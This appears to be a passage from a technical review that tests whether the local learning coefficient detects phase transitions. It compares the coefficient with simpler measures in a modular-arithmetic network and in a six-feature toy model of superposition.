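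A likely reason for the reversed order is that the two formulas describe different sets of weights. The formula for memorisation treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights, while the sampler varies both. Freezing weights can lower an LLC but not raise it, so 27,136 is a lower limit for the memorising solution in the full network. The assumption of frozen hidden weights also can't be quite right for this experiment, because with 1,024 features and about 1,120 training pairs, the output weights alone cannot fit every target exactly. To reach zero training loss, the network must also have adjusted its hidden weights.

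The formula for generalisation has the opposite problem, since it assumes that all 1,024 neurons are distinct and contribute independently. Cullen and colleagues add that if the solution effectively uses only $K_{\text{eff}}$ distinct neurons, one should replace $K$ with this smaller number. The value falls below 27,136 when

$$K_{\text{eff}}<\frac{27{,}136}{79}\approx344,$$

or about a third of the neurons. To fall below the lower limit for memorisation as well, the network could use no more than 35. If the share of distinct neurons were constant and below a third, the LLC could still grow linearly with the width, and it would fall during grokking.

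A large reduction is plausible if the neurons are periodic. If a neuron's weights follow a single frequency, its squared output is a combination of only nine functions of $a$ and $b$, one of which is a constant that all neurons share. There are 26 frequencies modulo 53, so such neurons span at most $26\times8+1=209$ dimensions, however many there are. A layer of 1,024 perfectly periodic neurons would therefore be far from generic. But the LLC of such a solution would eventually stop growing with the width, which doesn't fit the measured straight lines well. The periodic weights in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* also come from a network with a weight decay of 5, half a million times the standard setting here, so the quadratic network's neurons may be less periodic.

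The value of 80,896 is also too high for this task. The full table of 2,809 pairs with 53 outputs each contains 148,877 numbers. At a perfect fit, the Hessian rank cannot exceed this, so half the rank is at most about 74,400. The formula exceeds this limit because it assumes that any change in the matrices $Q_k$ changes the loss. Cullen and colleagues state this condition and verify it in an example with inputs spread over a sphere, but when each input marks one value of $a$ and one of $b$, some changes in $Q_k$ leave the loss unchanged.

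The sampler uses only the training pairs, which lowers the limit to about 29,700. A generic solution of the full network would reach this limit whether it memorises or generalises, so the LLC can fall during grokking only if the generalising solution is special, for example because it uses fewer than about 376 distinct neurons. Beyond that width, adding neurons would no longer increase half the rank at a generic solution. If the measured line for $p=53$ keeps rising past that width, the growth must come from the amount of curvature and not from the number of curved directions.

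Cullen and colleagues partly address this by calling their value for generalisation a generic reference value and listing as a limitation that a trained network may have a lower LLC. They do not put numbers into both formulas or mention that the resulting order is the reverse of what they measured. Their theory shows that memorising and generalising solutions can have different LLCs, but it doesn't explain why the estimate falls. The natural next step would be to count the distinct neurons in the 100 trained networks, which requires only the final weights.

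## Feature arrangement in a toy model of superposition

For the quadratic network, the LLC formulas and the estimates ranked the two solutions in opposite orders. The toy model of superposition allows a stricter check. It has only 18 weights, researchers have derived the exact LLC of several of its solutions, and drawing its weights as arrows in a plane shows which solution the network has reached. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* lists such models among the easiest settings for confirming the transitions that singular learning theory predicts, so a failure here would be strong evidence against the LLC.

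### Six features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This can work if few features are active at the same time. The toy model takes six numbers, one for each feature, compresses them to two and then tries to recover all six:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

The matrix $W$ has two rows and six columns, and each column $W_i$ is a two-dimensional vector representing one feature. The vector $b$ contains six biases.

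*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Chen, Lau and colleagues, studies the sparsest case, in which each input has exactly one active feature, with a size $\mu$ between 0 and 1. When feature $i$ is active, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\,W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)$, which should equal $\mu$ for $j=i$ and zero otherwise. Two features don't interfere if $W_i$ and $W_j$ are at an obtuse angle, because the dot product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. They do interfere if the angle is acute. A negative $b_j$ can suppress this interference, but it also distorts output $j$ when feature $j$ is active.

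The simplest good solution is a square, with four arrows of length 1 at right angles and zero biases. It recovers four features perfectly and ignores the other two. Each ignored feature is active in a sixth of the inputs and has a mean square of 1/3 when active, so it adds 1/18 to the loss. The network can instead arrange five or six longer arrows as a regular pentagon or hexagon, which recovers more features with a small error in each. It can also give an ignored feature a bias of 1/12, so that the output for that feature is always the feature's average. This lowers the loss by 0.007.

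Chen and colleagues show that these arrangements are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. For six features, they classify 18 families, including squares in which large negative biases switch off some of the arrows. They do not claim that the list is complete.

### Exact and estimated LLCs

The table lists five of these arrangements. The losses and LLCs come from Chen and colleagues, with the standard deviation of each estimate in brackets. The weight norms are calculated from the squared norms they list, and the Hessian traces from the second derivatives of their loss formula.

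| Arrangement | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC | Hessian trace | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.111 | unknown | 5.3 (0.04) | undefined | at least 2.0 |
| Square, one positive bias | 0.104 | unknown | 5.8 (1.5) | undefined | at least 2.0 |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) | 7.2 | at least 2.7 |
| Pentagon, one positive bias | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) | 8.9 | 3.6 |

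The exact LLC here is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 of the 18 directions. At the hexagon the loss rises quadratically in all 17, so the LLC is 8.5. The pentagon leaves one feature unrepresented. If that feature's bias is negative, small changes to the bias (one weight) and the arrow (two weights) don't affect the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7. If the bias is positive, it has a single best value and the arrow must have length zero, so the LLC is again 8.5.

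In all three cases, the LLC is half the Hessian rank. The most complete ground truth available therefore can't show that the LLC has an advantage over the exact rank, which is easy to compute for a network with 18 weights.

The squares are harder to analyse. Turning two perpendicular arrows towards each other creates interference, but turning them apart does not, so the loss curves upward on one side only. The second derivatives then depend on the direction of approach. The theory behind the LLC doesn't strictly apply either, because it assumes a smoother loss. For a model with four features, Chen and colleagues obtain values between 4 and 5.5 for the square, depending on the side. For six features they have only estimates. Exact values would be most useful for the squares, because almost all the transitions they saw in training start from some kind of square.

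All three estimates with a known exact value are slightly too high. The LLC can be at most half the number of weights, which is 9 here. Two of the estimates exceed this limit, but by less than one standard deviation.

The sampler settings may have exaggerated the differences between arrangements. Chen and colleagues chose the step size by hand, from 0.0000005 for the arrangements with the highest loss to 0.00005 for those with the lowest. They always ran 10,000 steps, so the chains at the high-loss arrangements spread out much less, which lowers the estimate. But the exact ranges for four features rank the squares in the same order as the estimates, so the order is probably right.

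Chen and colleagues also tested the exact values by predicting when a Bayesian learner's preference changes from the pentagon to the hexagon as the number of examples grows. The free energy formula predicts a change at about 600 examples, and in their sampling experiments it happened between 600 and 700. The prediction also depends on the weight norm, because the prior favours small weights. With only the loss and the LLC, the formula would predict the change too early, at about 445 examples.

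### Jumps during training

Chen and colleagues started their main training runs close to a square arrangement so that the network would pass through high-loss arrangements early. In about a quarter of 30 seeds, the network moved from one arrangement to another. The loss typically stayed on a plateau and then dropped, and the estimated LLC jumped in every transition. In several of these runs, a square with one positive bias became a pentagon. In another 400 runs, which started from samples of the Bayesian posterior, the plateaus with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs.

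This is good evidence on timing, because the arrows mark each transition's date without using the LLC. The timing is slightly imprecise because Chen and colleagues estimated the LLC every 30 epochs and smoothed it over six estimates. The evidence on specificity is weaker, because they plot individual curves only for runs with a transition, so the curves cannot show how often the estimate jumps without one.

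The size of the jumps is also less reliable than their timing. Chen and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout training, so some chains escaped from high-loss arrangements and lowered the estimate there. Once the network moves to a lower-loss arrangement, chains have less opportunity to escape, which adds to the rise in the estimate.

With the training settings, a direction counts substantially towards the estimated LLC if its curvature is above about 0.01 to 0.03. The direction that stretches one arrow of the square has a curvature of 0.44, so it counts almost fully. The estimated LLC is therefore much closer to a count of curved directions here than in the language model, and is not just a rescaled Hessian trace.

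### Simpler measures at the same transitions

The loss shows all of these transitions, so the LLC adds no information about their timing in this model. Most of the arrangements also have their own loss level, and Chen and colleagues used these levels to match plateaus to arrangements.

The weight norm should detect the main transition as well as the LLC does. When the arrangement changes from a square with one positive bias to a pentagon, the norm rises from about 2.0 to 2.7 and the estimated LLC rises from 5.8 to 7.7, both increases of about a third. However, the norm can also drift while the arrangement stays the same, because the negative bias of an ignored feature can take any value without affecting the loss. Leaving the biases out of the norm would avoid this.

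The Hessian trace distinguishes the pentagon from the two arrangements with a higher LLC. It also distinguishes those two from each other, which the exact LLC does not. How the trace changes during the transition from a square to a pentagon is harder to predict, because its value near a square depends on which side the weights approach from.

Effective rank does not distinguish the arrangements before and after these transitions. The arrows in a regular polygon are evenly spaced around the origin, so the two singular values of $W$ are equal and the effective rank is 2 for the square, the pentagon and the hexagon. At most, it might change briefly while the arrows move.

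### A jump in effective rank

A later experiment, published in 2026 as a forum post without peer review, used effective rank to define the event. The experimenter trained a toy model with a two-dimensional bottleneck and looked for runs in which the effective rank of the weights stayed at about 1.81 and then jumped to 2.00. Only about a quarter of 20 seeds clearly showed this pattern. In those runs, the estimated LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

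This event differs from the transitions that Chen and colleagues studied. An effective rank of 1.81 means that one singular value is about 2.6 times the other, or about 1.6 times if the effective rank is calculated from squared singular values. The jump therefore shows the arrows becoming more evenly spread across the two dimensions. A change from a square to a pentagon would not count as an event under this definition, even though the network gains a feature.

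The experiment uses effective rank to define the event, so it can't also evaluate effective rank as a detector. It tests whether the LLC responds to a change in effective rank, but not whether the loss, the norm or the trace would have responded as well.

The positive result is also weaker than it looks, partly because it rests on about five runs. If the LLC at the jump were equally likely to be above or below a typical value, it would be above in all five runs 1 time in 32. A simpler explanation than a response to the jump is that the LLC may rise throughout training. Because the jump comes late, the LLC would then be higher there than at most random points in the run. A stricter test would compare the LLC's change across the jump with its change over equally long stretches just before and after.

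The other 15 or so seeds are only weak evidence against the LLC, because the event did not occur in a clear form in those runs. About one run in five got stuck in a worse solution. Neubauer and Assis, who trained 4,000 toy models and released the weights, also often found features that had stopped responding and stayed that way for the whole run. Such runs would make good controls, since they use the same data and settings as the runs with a jump.

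The method used to date transitions can reverse a result. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy, computed from the loss and the estimated LLC, is related to the time between transitions. In 60 runs of the toy model, Lakkapragada dated the transitions by drops in the smoothed loss curve and found that the time increased with the change in free energy. With a cruder method that did not use smoothing, the time decreased instead. Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive. Even a clear relationship would not have been a forecast, because the calculation uses the free energy after the transition as well as before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition.

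### The control at low sparsity

The forum experiment's main argument against the LLC comes from a control at a sparsity of 0.3, where the model keeps exactly two features, one for each dimension, and so has no superposition and no jump. The total drift of the estimated LLC was about three times as large there as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The experimenter concluded that this refutes the claim that LLC drift tracks circuit formation.

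It does refute the idea that a large total drift means a circuit has formed. But total drift is a crude statistic. Suppose the LLC climbs steadily from 2 to 8 in one run, while in another it stays at 5 and then jumps to 7. The first run drifts three times as far, but only the second has a jump, which is easy to see from the curves. Hoogland and colleagues look at turning points in the curve, not its total change.

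The two sparsities also give the network different data, which alone can change the estimated LLC. If sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero, as is usual, each feature is active in 70% of inputs at a sparsity of 0.3 and in 30% at 0.7. The mean square of each feature is then 2.3 times as large at the lower sparsity, and the average product of two features is 5.4 times as large. The curvature of the loss depends on these averages. With a strong pull towards the checkpoint, the estimated LLC is roughly proportional to the curvature, so the threefold difference in drift could come from the data alone. The data would matter much less with a weak pull and long chains. The code and sampler settings therefore need checking before one relies on this control.

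Neubauer and Assis started 200 runs at each of ten sparsities from the same hexagon. After only 13 epochs, when the arrows had had little time to move, the estimated LLC already differed between sparsities and was highest at a sparsity of 0.892. They advise comparing LLC estimates only within one sparsity.

Another experiment by Lakkapragada shows that the data can affect an LLC estimate even when the exact LLC stays the same. For polynomials fitted to inputs from a short interval, the estimated LLC was below the theoretical value, and shorter intervals gave lower estimates. This is probably because high powers of small numbers are so close to zero that their coefficients have little effect on the sampler. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials coincide on a short interval, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

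The best sparsity also depends on the kind of input, so results are harder to transfer between versions of the model. Neubauer and Assis used features that are either 0 or 1. In the sparsest case, a hexagon with arrows of length $\sqrt2$ and biases of −1 recovers every feature perfectly. With the graded features of Chen and colleagues, the same hexagon has a loss of 0.083, higher than the pentagon's.

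The timing result is a more serious problem for the LLC than the drift. In the forum experiment, features emerged at around step 700, well before the jump in effective rank, but the LLC changed measurably at the later jump. If the circuit forms when the network begins to represent the features, the LLC did not detect it. The same may be true in modular addition, where the estimated LLC follows the late clean-up. A large gradient early in training could also be hiding a rise in the estimate. Plotting the gradient norm around step 700 could help check this.

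### Responding to any change in degeneracy

A defender of the LLC can reply that it measures degeneracy and should change whenever degeneracy does. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network still learns to represent two features and ignore the rest. This changes which weights matter, so on this view the LLC should change too, and its change in the control is not a false alarm.

The reply is correct, but it means giving up the claim that the LLC specifically detects circuit formation. If the LLC responds to every change in degeneracy, a researcher can't conclude from a change in the LLC that a circuit has formed. Hoogland and colleagues claim only that most of their stages coincide with changes in structure or behaviour. The LLC could still be useful as a general sign that something has changed, but the loss also provides this and requires no sampling.

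The LLC would be a better detector than the loss if it detected changes that leave the loss the same. In the toy model with four features, suppose that large negative biases have switched off two of the square's four arrows. The loss is the same whether these two are neighbours or opposites. The exact LLC is between 2 and 3.5 for neighbours and between 2.5 and 4 for opposites, again depending on the side of approach. The LLC can therefore differ where the loss does not, but only by about 0.5, and its estimates for similar squares with six features have a standard deviation of about 0.9. Effective rank separates the two cases much more clearly. If the switched-off arrows have shrunk to almost nothing, effective rank is close to 2 when the remaining arrows are perpendicular and close to 1 when they point in opposite directions.
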